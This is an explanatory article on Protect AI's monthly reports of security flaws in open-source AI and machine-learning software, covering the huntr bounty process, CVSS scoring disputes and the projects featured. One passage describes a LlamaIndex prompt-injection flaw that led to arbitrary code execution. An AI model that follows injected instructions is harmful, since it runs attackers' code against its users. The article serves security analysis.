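# Protect AI's monthly vulnerability reports on open-source AI and machine learning software

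## How a bug report became an entry in a monthly report

Protect AI, a Seattle security company, published monthly online reports on security flaws in open-source software for artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. It published at least twelve, one a month from November 2023 through October 2024. Each report briefly described a few flaws and listed all of them in a table, with a severity rating, the state of the fix and a recommended action. Outside researchers reported most of the flaws for money through huntr, Protect AI's bug bounty platform.

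### Protect AI and huntr

Former employees of Amazon Web Services and Oracle founded Protect AI in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Protect AI finds vulnerabilities in open-source AI and machine learning tools* (2024). In August 2023 the company bought huntr.dev, a bounty site for open-source software in general, which Adam Nygate had founded in 2020. Protect AI said in its press release that huntr had a network of more than 10,000 researchers and ranked fifth in the world in 2022 among organisations that issue CVE identifiers.

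A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2023-6753, is a public serial number for one known flaw. Only approved organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), may assign these identifiers. Because huntr was a CNA, Protect AI gained the power to assign them when it acquired the site. The US government keeps its own catalogue of CVEs, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and rates them under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), according to *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of December 11, 2023* (2023), a bulletin from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10, with 0.1 to 3.9 rated low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical. The CNA can also score a flaw, and its score may differ from the NVD's.

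After the purchase, huntr paid only for flaws in AI and machine learning projects on its own list. These could be ordinary software flaws, so a researcher needed to know how to break into a web server but not much about neural networks. In a 2023 FAQ for existing users, huntr kept "traditional software vulnerabilities" in scope as long as they affected AI systems, and offered up to ten times the usual bounty for flaws that let an attacker read or alter a model or its training data. Marcello Salvati, a Protect AI researcher who helped sort incoming reports, guessed in *AI Threat Research*, an episode of the company's MLSecOps Podcast, that 99% of what was on huntr was traditional network services and web applications.

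### From submission to public record

To take part, a researcher logged in to huntr with a GitHub account and picked one of a hundred or so projects. Dan McInerney, who sorted reports alongside Salvati, told beginners to read huntr's page of published flaws first. He also called file uploads and downloads a hot spot in these projects, because machine learning software handles so many files. A 2025 version of huntr's *Participation Guidelines* gives the clearest account of the next steps, though the time limits may have been different in 2023 and 2024.

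1. The researcher filed a report through huntr's form, with a proof of concept: code or commands that show the attack working. Only the researcher, the project's maintainers (the people responsible for the code) and huntr's staff could read it.
2. The maintainers decided whether the flaw was real. If they did not answer, huntr's staff decided for them within 45 days.
3. For a valid flaw huntr paid the researcher and, where applicable, assigned a CVE. The maintainers then wrote a patch, or accepted one from the researcher, and huntr paid for that as well.
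4. The report and any CVE joined a queue for publication 90 days after the submission. Maintainers could ask for longer.

It is less clear who checked a given report. In its 2023 FAQ, huntr promised that either a maintainer or a member of staff had approved every report behind a CVE. It also described public disclosure without an unresponsive maintainer's approval as a goal, which suggests that this process was not yet working smoothly when the monthly reports began. Under huntr's *Terms of Service* as of April 2024, validation was a matter between the researcher and the maintainer, and huntr was "not usually responsible" for it. Yet Salvati said on the podcast that he and McInerney were the first people to look at any report. These accounts are consistent if staff filtered the reports, maintainers ruled on them, and staff stepped in when maintainers did not respond. But the monthly tables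 had no column for who had confirmed a flaw, so readers could not tell whether it was a maintainer or Protect AI's own employees.

Under the 2024 terms, researchers also assigned their rights in a report to huntr and agreed not to tell anyone about the flaw before publication. This allowed Protect AI to reuse the material in its monthly reports and products.

CVE-2023-6753, a path traversal flaw in MLflow, went through the whole process. MLflow is a program for storing and tracking models, and a path traversal flaw lets an attacker reach off-limits files by manipulating a file path. On Windows machines, an attacker could use this one to write files where they did not belong. As CNA, huntr published the CVE on 13 December 2023, and the copy in GCVE's *CVE-2023-6753* (2023) has links from that day to the researcher's report on huntr and to the MLflow code change that fixed the flaw. MLflow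 2.9.2 included the fix. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency added an assessment to the official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-6753*: a proof of concept existed, attackers could not automate the attack, and its technical impact was "total".

Protect AI's *February Vulnerability Report* later listed the flaw as an arbitrary file write and advised users to upgrade. SecurityWeek's *Eight Vulnerabilities Disclosed in the AI Development Supply Chain* gives its severity score as 9.6, which is critical. The CVE had already been public for at least seven weeks when the February issue came out, so anyone who followed new CVEs closely could have learned of the flaw and installed the fix before the end of the year.

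Some entries had no CVE identifier. Protect AI's *March Vulnerability Report* marks one entry, for an unsafe way of creating temporary files in ClearML, as "No CVE Assigned". The May 2024 issue lists a command injection flaw in Paddle at the top of its table with a score of 9.8, but gives the identifier as "N/A", so readers had no number to look up in a public database.

### What an issue contained

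The introduction hardly changed from month to month. Protect AI gave the size of the huntr community (13,000 members at first, 15,000 from February 2024) and warned that AI tools "likely come out of the box with vulnerabilities" that could lead to a complete takeover. It also said how much notice the maintainers had received and offered help by email.

The highlighted flaws came next, usually three, each with a line headed "Impact" and a few sentences of explanation. Protect AI (2023) highlighted five in the first issue. One was a remote code execution flaw in H2O-3, a program that trains models automatically from uploaded data. Such a flaw lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine over a network. The impact line reads "Server takeover leading to foothold in network and theft of sensitive data". According to the short, plain explanation, H2O-3 let users upload models written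 in Java and would run any malicious code an attacker hid in one.

The table came last and, in its fullest form, had columns for the CVE, a title, the severity in words, the CVSS score, whether the flaw had a fix, and a recommendation. The May table lists CVE-2024-2928, a way of reading local files through MLflow, as a high-severity flaw with a score of 7.5 and a fix, and the recommendation is to upgrade to version 2.11.3. The recommendations for several flaws in AnythingLLM, an application for chatting with documents, are harder to use because the "version" to upgrade to is a 40-character code that identifies one change in the project's source, not a release that a user could download by name.

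In the November 2023 table, six of the 15 flaws had no fix, and four of those six were critical. For the unfixed flaws, Protect AI advised restricting access to the application. Every row is marked as fixed in the tables for January 2024 and for May to September 2024. A remedy could be a documentation change instead of a patch. When Protect AI (2024) highlighted a code execution flaw in PyTorch Serve, a program for running trained models on a server, in the April issue, the maintainers responded by updating their security documentation so that users would avoid exposing themselves.

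Protect AI credits the two 2023 issues to McInerney, its lead AI threat researcher, and Salvati, a senior engineer and researcher. Its *Threat Research* listing puts the January to August 2024 issues under their names as well. They had also triaged the findings they wrote up, and had sometimes found the flaws themselves. The April issue highlights a flaw in FastAPI, a framework for building web services, that lets an attacker freeze a server, and McInerney credited Salvati on the podcast with what appears to be the same discovery. The monthly reports were therefore not an independent check on huntr's decisions, though this doesn't make the entries wrong.

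### The exploit repository and Sightline

Protect AI also turned some of the findings into tools. The first issue linked to a public repository, ai-exploits, which contains Metasploit modules and Nuclei templates. Security professionals can use the modules to attack a system and show that it is vulnerable, while the templates scan large numbers of servers for a flaw. The description copied on Ecosyste.ms includes a video of one module attacking Ray, a system for distributed training that was among the November highlights. The company later added templates and modules for flaws in BentoML, Gradio and FastAPI in its *Red Team Tools Release*. An attacker could exploit the BentoML flaw, another April highlight, by sending a single request with an operating system command packed into a Python object. The server ran the command when it unpacked the object.

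Protect AI launched Sightline, a searchable vulnerability database built on huntr's findings, on 6 May 2024. Anyone could browse the published findings, and paying customers could also see undisclosed flaws, on average 30 days before they became public. In the January issue of the monthly report, Protect AI (2024) had linked each highlighted flaw to its original huntr report, and it did the same in April and May. In the June issue it linked the highlights to Sightline instead. Sightline outlasted the known run of reports. In June 2026 its front page, Protect AI's *The First AI/ML Supply Chain Vulnerability Database*, still advertised early access and reported 56 flaws that were not yet public.

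### Forty-five days' notice

In the first issue, Protect AI stated that it had reported every flaw to the maintainers at least 45 days before publication. It repeated this statement from January through August 2024, and the August issue is the last on record to include it. In the September issue, Protect AI wrote only that it had notified maintainers "prior to publishing this report". It left the rest of the sentence, about working with maintainers on a timely fix, unchanged and gave no reason for removing the 45-day minimum. The new wording is weaker, but it isn't evidence that maintainers got less time.

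The promise covered only the time between telling the maintainers about a flaw and publishing the monthly report, which had to be at least 45 days. A flaw could become public earlier, through its CVE. CVE-2023-6753 was published more than 45 days before the February issue, so the promise would have been kept even if MLflow's maintainers had first learned of the flaw from the CVE. They knew about it earlier, since a fix already existed by then. A flaw that waited out huntr's 90-day queue would also have met the 45-day minimum.

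Notice mattered more for flaws that were published without a fix, as six were in November 2023. Protect AI had launched the AI programme that August and said that everything on the list had been discovered since then, so the maintainers of those six projects or components had between 45 days' and a little under four months' notice. The page listing the unfixed flaws also linked to a collection of exploits, but the link alone does not show whether the collection included attacks on any of the six.

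### Dates of the series

SiliconANGLE covered the January 2024 issue on 18 January, the day of its release. It covered the July issue on 18 July (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and its *New report identifies critical vulnerabilities found in open-source tools used in AI* (2024) appeared on 15 August, also on release day. All three dates are the third Thursday of the month, so Protect AI probably worked to a schedule, at least in 2024.

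Two issues are known mainly from indirect evidence. The December 2023 issue is listed in the index of Protect AI's *Threat Research* pages. For October 2024, Masterhacks' Spanish-language article *Investigadores descubren vulnerabilidades en modelos de IA y ML de código abierto* links to the original on Protect AI's site, and Vumetric's *Researchers Uncover Vulnerabilities in Open-Source AI and ML Models* (2024) dates the news story about the issue's findings to 29 October. The October 2024 issue is the latest known, but it may not have been the last, since no announcement that Protect AI was stopping has been found.

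### The closure of huntr's open-source programme

Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, agreed in 2025 to buy Protect AI. SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI* put the price at $650–700 million, based on earlier press estimates. Huntr, the source of the findings, says it changed hands that July. It stopped accepting reports on open-source software on 30 June 2026 and locked the ones it had on 31 July. Any reports still unprocessed stay private, and the researcher gets no bounty. A separate programme for flaws in model file formats stayed open.

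The main reason huntr gave for ending the bounties was the burden that triaging reports put on maintainers. Its announcement, *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, also cites slow triage, duplicate reports and arguments over CVSS scores. The company replaced the bounties with competitions, due to start on 12 June 2026, in which contestants attack an AI agent in a closed environment and software judges whether they have succeeded.

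Maintainers had been complaining as well. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, stopped accepting reports through huntr because, according to its *huntr.com discontinued*, "the volume exploded and the quality imploded." The foundation suspected that AI writing tools were part of the cause, and found huntr's reports especially sloppy even among submissions that were by then mostly AI-assisted. This describes huntr's last period and isn't evidence about the reports of 2023 and 2024, but it does make huntr's stated reason easier to believe.

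The closure may also make the original bug reports unavailable. Researchers and maintainers kept access to their old reports until 30 August 2026, and huntr told them to export what they needed because it could not guarantee access after the end of October. It did not mention the public pages that the monthly reports link to, so those links may no longer work. For a flaw like CVE-2023-6753, losing the huntr page would remove the researcher's own account of the attack, but the CVE record and the change to MLflow's code are on other sites.

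## Which software the reports featured

The eleven monthly reports with a known total together contain about 245 entries. Until February 2024, most entries were for machine learning infrastructure, the software that engineers use to train, store and run models. From March 2024, a large share, and in some months most, were for software built around large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. AnythingLLM, LoLLMs (a web interface for running language models) and Lunary (a toolkit for running and monitoring products that use language models) recur most often.

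In the table, a plus sign means that the project may have had more entries than the number given.

| Issue | Entries | Main projects |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 15 | H2O-3 (4+), MLflow (4+), Ray (3+), ModelDB (1+) |
| December 2023 | unknown | unknown |
| January 2024 | 8 | MLflow (5), Transformers, ClearML, Paddle (1 each) |
| February 2024 | 8 | MLflow (5), Transformers, Triton, Gradio (1 each) |
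| March 2024 | 9 | AnythingLLM (most), ClearML (1) |
| April 2024 | 48 | AnythingLLM (3+), Lunary (3+), LlamaIndex (2+), LoLLMs (2+) |
| May 2024 | 32 | LoLLMs (8), AnythingLLM (7), ZenML (5) |
| June 2024 | 31 | Lunary (9), AnythingLLM (6), LoLLMs (4) |
| July 2024 | 20 | LoLLMs (3+), AnythingLLM (2+), ZenML (1+), LocalAI (1+) |
| August 2024 | 20 | Lunary, LiteLLM, AnythingLLM, setuptools (1+ each) |
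| September 2024 | 20 | Lunary (5+), LiteLLM, Gradio (1+ each) |
| October 2024 | 34 | Lunary (3+), LocalAI (2+), ChuanhuChatGPT, Deep Java Library (1+ each) |

The November project counts come from SecurityWeek's *Over a Dozen Exploitable Vulnerabilities Found in AI/ML Tools*, which lists 11 of the 15 flaws. Dark Reading's *Unpatched Critical Vulnerabilities Open AI Models to Takeover* adds ModelDB, a platform for managing models. The April counts cover only the 16 critical flaws, which BeyondMachines' *Multiple flaws found in AI systems, at least 16 critical* lists individually.

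October's total is less certain because it comes from the press. ChannelE2E's *Open-Source AI, ML Tools Plagued With Vulnerabilities* gives 34, while The Hacker News reported "a little over three dozen", or at least 37. Press totals for other months were sometimes slightly off. SecurityWeek's *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Tools* put the June issue at 32 flaws, but Protect AI's own introduction and table both give 31.

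### From infrastructure to language-model applications

Ten of the 16 entries in January and February 2024 were for MLflow. The other six were for Hugging Face's Transformers (a library for building and running models), ClearML, the deep learning framework Paddle, Gradio (which builds web interfaces for models) and Triton, Nvidia's server for running trained models. None was for an application built around a language model.

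The reports quickly shifted toward language-model software. In March, Protect AI wrote that the month's most interesting flaws were in AnythingLLM. In April, 11 of the 16 critical flaws were in software for language models: AnythingLLM, Lunary, LoLLMs, LocalAI (which runs models on the user's own hardware) and LlamaIndex (a library that connects models to data).

Protect AI's tables for May and June name the project in every row, so it is possible to count these two months in full.

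| Project | What it does | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoLLMs | Web interface for language models | 8 | 4 |
| AnythingLLM | Chat with documents | 7 | 6 |
| Lunary | Monitoring of language-model products | 3 | 9 |
| ZenML | Machine learning pipelines | 5 | 0 |
| MLflow | Storing and tracking models | 3 | 0 |
| AutoGPT | Agent that carries out tasks with a language model | 3 | 0 |
| Triton | Running trained models on a server | 0 | 3 |
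| Neural Compressor | Intel's tool for shrinking models | 0 | 2 |
| Qdrant | Database for AI search | 0 | 2 |
| Others | | 3 | 5 |
| Total | | 32 | 31 |

The "others" in May were Paddle, LlamaIndex and LangChain, another library for building on language models. In June they were ChuanhuChatGPT (a graphical interface for ChatGPT), Deep Java Library, Gradio, the web-scraping tool Scrapy and the machine learning library scikit-learn. Software built around language models had 23 of the 32 entries in May and 20 of the 31 in June, or about two thirds over the two months. The reports continued to cover infrastructure, and all three flaws that Protect AI highlighted in June were in Triton and Neural Compressor, even though Lunary had more entries than the two combined.

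### Three flaws in plain terms

The H2O-3 flaw in the first report, CVE-2023-6016, existed because a model uploaded in Java is a program, so loading it runs any code its author included. According to SecurityWeek, a default installation was open to the network and didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could take it over this way.

Several later entries have the same basic problem. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Platforms* describes a flaw in Transformers, which automatically loaded a vocabulary file from a remote repository without restrictions, so a malicious file could run code on the user's computer. In February Protect AI highlighted another Transformers flaw that a researcher had shown to be potentially "wormable", meaning an attack could spread from one victim to the next. This group of flaws is probably the most particular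 to machine learning, because people in the field routinely download and share models.

Whether all of these are flaws is also debatable. The PyTorch Serve flaw that Protect AI highlighted in April affected only servers whose owners had exposed them to the network, and the remedy was new documentation. According to BeyondMachines, the entry had no CVE at the maintainers' request.

MLflow stores files for its users and returns them on request. The server has to check that the file path in each request stays inside the folders meant for sharing, but MLflow's checks repeatedly missed ways of writing a path that led outside them. Depending on the flaw, an attacker could read, overwrite or delete files unrelated to MLflow.

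Reading files could be enough for a wider break-in because servers often store passwords and login keys as files. Overwriting files could be worse, because an attacker who added their own key to the right file could then log in to the server. Protect AI noted in January that these issues did not affect customers who use the hosted version of MLflow from Databricks, the company behind the software.

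Several entries concerned the same weak spot. In *Hacking AI* (June 2023), Protect AI had already reported two ways around an earlier fix. The January and February issues include further bypasses. In May, Protect AI listed two more ways to read local files, one of them (CVE-2024-3848) again titled as a bypass. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, has an October 2026 report that attackers had successfully exploited CVE-2024-3848, more than two years after the fix.

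Several organisations can share one Lunary server, each with its own projects, prompts and datasets. Before showing or changing a record, the server should check that the user is logged in and has a right to that record. Lunary left out the second check in many places, so a user of one organisation could see, edit or delete another's data by requesting it by its identifier. Security researchers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

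All nine Lunary entries in June concern what a user is allowed to do. One flaw let an ordinary member become the owner of an organisation, and another let someone on a free plan add members to a project. In August Protect AI highlighted a related flaw that let people removed from an organisation still change its templates, because Lunary did not cancel their old access tokens.

### Ordinary web flaws in AI tools

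None of these Lunary flaws involves the behaviour of a language model, and a payroll system or an online shop could have the same ones. The May and June titles show how common such flaws were. The table below sorts entries by cause when their titles name both a cause and a result.

| Type of flaw | May | June | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or faulty permission checks | 8 | 11 | Lunary users could see another organisation's evaluation results |
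| Access to off-limits files | 6 | 11 | Attackers could overwrite files through a collection name in Qdrant |
| Running an attacker's commands or code | 9 | 1 | Attackers could inject commands when LoLLMs started its speech service |
| Attacks through a user's browser | 6 | 0 | A stored script in AnythingLLM could take over an administrator's account |
| Other | 3 | 8 | An invalid upload could shut down AnythingLLM |

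The first four types, all familiar from web applications, account for 52 of the 63 entries. The "other" group is also mostly conventional, including crashes, faulty memory access and forged log entries. No title in either month describes an attack that tricks a model into misbehaving. The closest is a way around AutoGPT's list of permitted system commands, which matters because AutoGPT lets a language model choose commands to run. An entry about scikit-learn storing training data unexpectedly is specific to machine learning, but it describes a data leak.

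April had a clearer exception, CVE-2024-3098 in LlamaIndex, titled "Prompt Injection leading to Arbitrary Code Execution". Prompt injection means giving a model text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, so the model's behaviour was part of the attack. The damage still came from ordinary software running code that it should have blocked.

Protect AI was open about this focus at the start. It began the November issue by saying that the industry had a security problem and "it's not in the prompts you type into chatbots". In later introductions it wrote instead of "unique security threats", which fits the flaws in model loading but not most of the May and June entries.

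Some entries were for general-purpose Python packages rather than AI software. In July Protect AI listed flaws in idna, which handles internet domain names in non-Latin scripts, and zipp, which reads zip files. Two of the three highlights in August were in setuptools, which developers use to package and install Python software, and netaddr, which handles network addresses. AI programs use packages like these, so the flaws can affect them, and huntr's rules allowed for that. But much other Python software uses them too, so including them makes the totals less useful as a measure of how secure AI projects are.

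### Repeated and older entries

At least three flaws seem to appear in two issues each.

- Paddle: the May and August tables both have a command injection flaw in a function called prune_by_memory_estimation, with the same title and score. The May entry had no CVE, so the two can't be matched by number.
- LoLLMs: in June Protect AI listed a failure to check Windows-style paths as CVE-2024-4315. The July table has an entry with the same title, score and recommended version.
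- AnythingLLM: the upload flaw that could shut down the server was CVE-2024-3153 in May. It has the same title and score in July.

The LoLLMs repeat was also one of July's three highlighted flaws. Another, a path traversal flaw in AnythingLLM, closely resembles CVE-2024-5211 from June, which also allowed an attacker to read, delete or overwrite files. If the AnythingLLM flaw is also a repeat, two of July's three "top" flaws had already appeared in the June table.

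Other pairs are harder to judge, and could be the same flaw described differently or two separate but related flaws. The April and August issues each list a template injection flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, but one description names a method in the code and the other a web address on the server. In September Protect AI listed a Lunary flaw that let users view and update any prompt. CVE-2024-5131, from June, had the same recommended version but covered only viewing.

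Removing the three clear repeats would only lower the overall total from about 245 to 242. Repeats matter more in an issue with only 20 entries, where a reader would reasonably assume that every entry is new.

The November issue's list was supposed to contain only flaws found since August 2023, but SecurityWeek's account of it includes CVE-2023-1177, an older MLflow flaw. MLflow's maintainers had released a fix on 2 March 2023, according to GCVE's *GHSA-xg73-94fp-g449*. The CVE record, as copied by GCVE (2023), gives a publication date of 24 March. Cyware's *Critical flaw in AI testing framework MLflow can lead to server* (2023) shows that CSO Online covered the flaw the next day and credited McInerney, who later co-wrote the monthly reports, with finding it.

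Protect AI had itself announced the discovery in *AIØD*. The November entry describes reading files through MLflow's "get-artifact" function, which matches the original announcement, and the CVE record still covers only versions before the March fix. The entry was therefore probably not a newer bypass listed under the old number, and the claim that everything on the list dated from August or later was wrong for at least this entry.

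Listing an old flaw could still help readers who had not upgraded. The Shadowserver Foundation, which runs decoy servers to record attacks, first saw attempts to exploit CVE-2023-1177 on 14 October 2023, about a month before the November issue came out. According to GCVE, Shadowserver was still seeing them in September 2026.

### The claim of 220% growth

In April 2024, Protect AI called that month's report its largest to date and said the number of vulnerabilities had grown 220%, from 15 in November to 48. The company called this growth a "trajectory" and credited it to its researchers and maintainers.

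The number of entries did not rise steadily in the months in between. The January, February and March issues had 8, 8 and 9 entries, all fewer than November's, and the number then rose more than fivefold the next month. November was also an unusual starting point because its issue covered everything since August, more than three months of work, while later issues were monthly.

The total also fell after April, to 32 in May, 31 in June and 20 in July. Even October's 34 was well below April's total, which remains the largest known for any of the reports. Measured from November to September, growth would be 33%.

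A likely cause of the April jump is the rise in reports submitted to huntr. In February 2024 Daryan Dehghanpisheh, a co-founder of Protect AI, told SecurityWeek that submissions had grown from perhaps three a week at the August launch to more than 15 a day, roughly a 35-fold increase. This growth had hardly affected the monthly totals by then. Checking a report and giving the maintainers time to fix the flaw could take months, so many winter reports may have become publishable only in the spring.

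The totals for July, August and September are also suspicious because all three are exactly 20. It seems more likely that Protect AI had settled on a length for the list than that the totals matched by coincidence. If so, they are a poor measure of how many flaws researchers were finding in those months.

### What the counts depend on

The totals in the January issue can't show which framework is the most vulnerable, because they cover only projects that huntr's researchers chose to examine, and the researchers did not examine them all equally closely. Some readers still treated the totals as a ranking, including BeyondMachines, whose *Four maximum severity issues reported in MLFlow* took the January findings to mean that MLflow was "the most vulnerable open-source machine learning framework".

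Many flaws in a project could appear in the reports only if huntr paid for them and researchers chose to spend time on the project. Finding flaws in a project probably drew more researchers to it. McInerney advised beginners to start with huntr's published flaws, which would lead them to projects where others had already found something. Once a researcher knows that Lunary fails to check permissions in one place, it makes sense to look for the same flaw elsewhere in it. Dark Reading also described bug hunting in AI software as still "in its infancy" in late 2023, so the first people to look closely at a project could expect to find many flaws.

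Dehghanpisheh told SecurityWeek that Protect AI's bounties brought in potential customers, and that "paying those bounties is cheaper than paying a salesperson."

The number of entries also depends on how researchers and huntr divided up a problem. Three of the Lunary entries in June are about deleting datasets without permission. Each has its own CVE, and they may be separate gaps in the code, but the recommended fix for all three was to upgrade to version 1.2.8. Similarly, version 9.5 was the recommended fix for five of the eight LoLLMs flaws in May. A flaw in one project could also add to another project's count. According to SecurityWeek, a critical ChuanhuChatGPT entry in June existed only because that program used an outdated, vulnerable version of Gradio.

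A large number of entries can still be evidence of poor security. Nine permission flaws in one month are good evidence that Lunary's developers had not built in access checks consistently, however many people were looking for flaws. But the counts don't reliably show which projects were safer, especially when a project had few entries or none. MLflow had three entries in May 2024 and none in June, but researchers kept finding flaws in it. CVELogic lists one from 2026, CVE-2026-3198, in which MLflow 3.9.0 failed to check users' permissions on several of its functions.

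## How severity was scored and presented

Readers could judge a flaw's severity from up to three parts of a monthly report. The table listed its CVSS score, which is calculated with a fixed formula. If Protect AI had highlighted the flaw, an "Impact" line also described in free text what an attacker might achieve. The introduction gave a general warning of complete takeovers, which stayed the same whatever the table contained.

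### The takeover warning and the tables

In Protect AI's February through July issues, the warning gave two examples of flaws that lead to a takeover: remote code execution without a login and local file inclusion. Remote code execution is itself a takeover, but local file inclusion makes a server reveal its files, which leads to a takeover only if they include something like a login key. In its May table, Protect AI scored two local file inclusion flaws in MLflow at 7.5, which is high but not critical.

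| Issue | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| January 2024 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| May 2024 | 7 | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| June 2024 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| July 2024 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

July also had one unrated entry. The warning best fits the two earliest of these issues. Ten of the 32 titles in May mention remote code execution or command injection, compared with two of the 31 in June. May also included a ZenML page that another website could embed to trick users into clicking (severity 4.3) and a timing error that let two ZenML users have the same username (3.1).

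The flaws in the May, June and July tables were rated about as severe as AI flaws on huntr generally. Of the 82 scored entries, 56 (68%) were high or critical. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) covers 6,427 huntr reports on AI projects and other open-source software. Of the AI flaws, 72% were high or critical (48.6% high and 23.6% critical), 25.7% were medium and 2.1% were low. Ayala and Garcia put the high or critical share of all flaws in the NVD in 2022 at 24.6%. They take the gap as a sign that flaws in AI software tend to be more severe, but some of it could come from how huntr's users scored their findings.

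### A CVSS score worked through

Each CVSS score has a "vector", a string of codes recording eight judgments about the flaw. For CVE-2023-6753, the MLflow flaw that let attackers write files on Windows machines, huntr chose these codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AV:N | The attack works over a network |
| AC:L | It needs no special conditions |
| PR:N | The attacker needs no account |
| UI:R | A user has to do something first |
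| S:C | The damage reaches beyond the vulnerable program ("scope changed") |
| C:H, I:H, A:H | High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability |

Each code stands for a number. The first four are multiplied together with a constant, 8.22, to give the exploitability part of the score: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835. The last three combine as 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915, and scope determines how the rest of the score is calculated.

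- If the scope is unchanged, the impact part is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.873. The two parts add up to 8.708, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8.
- If the scope is changed, a slightly different formula gives an impact part of 6.048, and CVSS multiplies the sum by 1.08. The result is 1.08 × (2.835 + 6.048) = 9.594, or 9.6 after rounding up.

The CVE Program's record of the MLflow flaw, as copied by GCVE, gives two severity scores. Huntr rated the flaw's scope "changed" and scored it 9.6 (critical), while the NVD rated the scope "unchanged" and scored it 8.8 (high). They agreed on the other seven judgments, so scope alone accounts for the difference. The right choice depends on whether the Windows files that an attacker could overwrite count as part of what MLflow controls or as a separate system, and either reading is defensible.

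The example also shows that 9.6 is the highest score for a flaw that needs a user's help, since every other code in the vector is at its worst value. This makes some of January's scores look too high. SecurityWeek lists CVE-2023-6709 at 10, but describes it as code execution when MLflow loads a malicious "recipe" configuration. Protect AI explained another MLflow flaw, probably also scored 10, by saying that users "could be fooled" into using a malicious data source. If a victim has to load the attacker's file, neither flaw should score 10.

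### Scores that differed or later fell

Several listed flaws have lower scores elsewhere.

| CVE | Issue | What an attacker could do | Score in the issue | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6019 | November | Run commands through Ray | 10 | 9.8 (huntr and NVD) |
| CVE-2023-6831 | January | Delete files through MLflow | 10 | 8.1 (huntr and NVD) |
| CVE-2023-6977 | January | Read files through MLflow | 10 | 7.5 (Vumetric) |
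| CVE-2023-6753 | February | Write files through MLflow | 9.6 | 8.8 (NVD) |
| CVE-2023-6940 | February | Run commands through a malicious MLflow configuration | 9.0 | 8.8 (Vumetric) |

The reports' scores come from SecurityWeek's coverage, including its list for February. All four MLflow flaws drop from critical to high under the lower scores, two of which come from Vumetric, a public index of CVEs. These five flaws aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often the reports' scores were too high.

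The GitLab Advisory Database still gives CVE-2023-6831 a score of 10, with a vector in which the attacker needs no account and the scope is changed. GCVE's *CVE-2023-6831* (2023) lists huntr's vector, which requires a basic account and leaves the scope unchanged, as the NVD's does. Either change alone would have left the flaw critical, at 9.6 or 9.1, but together they lower the score to 8.1. Huntr last edited its entry on 13 February 2024, almost four weeks after the January issue, so Protect AI probably printed the score that huntr had at the time.

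Protect AI also seems to have revised the November table after publishing it. At the time, SecurityWeek listed the Ray command injection flaw with a score of 10 and called two file-reading flaws in Ray critical, and GBHackers listed those two at 9.3. The table on Protect AI's site now opens with scores of 7.5, 7.5 and 9.8, and its other critical rows exactly match the other critical flaws reported in the press. The first three rows are therefore almost certainly the Ray flaws, and the issue originally had ten critical entries instead of eight. GCVE's *CVE-2023-6019* (2023) dates huntr's last edit of the command injection record to 6 December 2023, six days after Ray's developers publicly objected to the findings. The objection may have prompted the lower scores, but there is no direct evidence of this.

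In a broader comparison, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for huntr.dev* (2023) found that, as of 23 December, huntr and the NVD's analysts agreed on 225 of 320 judgments (70.3%) across 40 CVEs, an average of more than two disagreements per CVE. A month later, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for huntr.dev* (2024) counted 226 agreements. The sample includes CVEs from 2022, when huntr still covered all kinds of open-source software. Huntr's rating was not always the higher one. For CVE-2022-3993, huntr rated the impact on integrity as low and the NVD rated it as high.

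Scores within a single table could also be hard to compare. Protect AI's June table lists three Lunary flaws that let people delete datasets without permission, scored 9.1, 8.2 and 7.5. The one titled "Unauthenticated delete any dataset" has the lowest score, even though an attack that needs no login should score higher, other things being equal. In May, creating a "radar" in Lunary without paying was rated high severity at 7.5, the same score as reading files through MLflow, while creating an evaluation without paying was rated medium at 5.3.

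Some maintainers also complained that reports overstated severity. For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) surveyed 51 maintainers who had confirmed flaws through huntr, and nine listed this as a problem. In a second survey, of 90 maintainers, it ranked fourth among 12 challenges. Eleven of 17 interviewees had received reports with overstated severity, and seven noticed that such reports assumed an attacker who already had administrator rights. One said that researchers would "check off all the maximums" in the hope of a larger bounty or a CVE.

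But six interviewees thought the reported severity was accurate or close to it, and maintainers have a reason to prefer lower scores for their own software. The study covered open-source projects in general and recruited mostly people who had used huntr before the monthly reports began, so it is better evidence about huntr's incentives than about particular entries in the reports.

### Which flaws Protect AI highlighted

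Protect AI did not always highlight the flaws with the highest scores. In June, it highlighted the highest-scoring flaw in the table, an SQL injection (a way of slipping commands into a database query) in Intel's Neural Compressor, rated 10. It also highlighted two flaws in Nvidia's Triton, one rated 5.5 and the other, which let attackers forge log entries, rated 4.3, the lowest score in the table. The introduction mentioned critical flaws in Triton, but Protect AI did not highlight the one in the table, rated 9.0.

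The May report highlighted three vulnerabilities. One was a crash in AnythingLLM rated 6.5, although 21 other entries had higher scores. Another was a code execution flaw in LoLLMs that doesn't clearly match any title in the table, so readers could not easily find its score.

Protect AI's first highlight in July was a ZenML flaw that let ordinary users gain the privileges of a service account. In the impact line, Protect AI warned that the flaw could compromise "the entire system". The same flaw is listed last in the table, with "N/A" for severity and a score of 0.0. The zero was probably a placeholder for a flaw nobody had scored yet, since a CVSS score of 0.0 means no severity, which would contradict the highlight.

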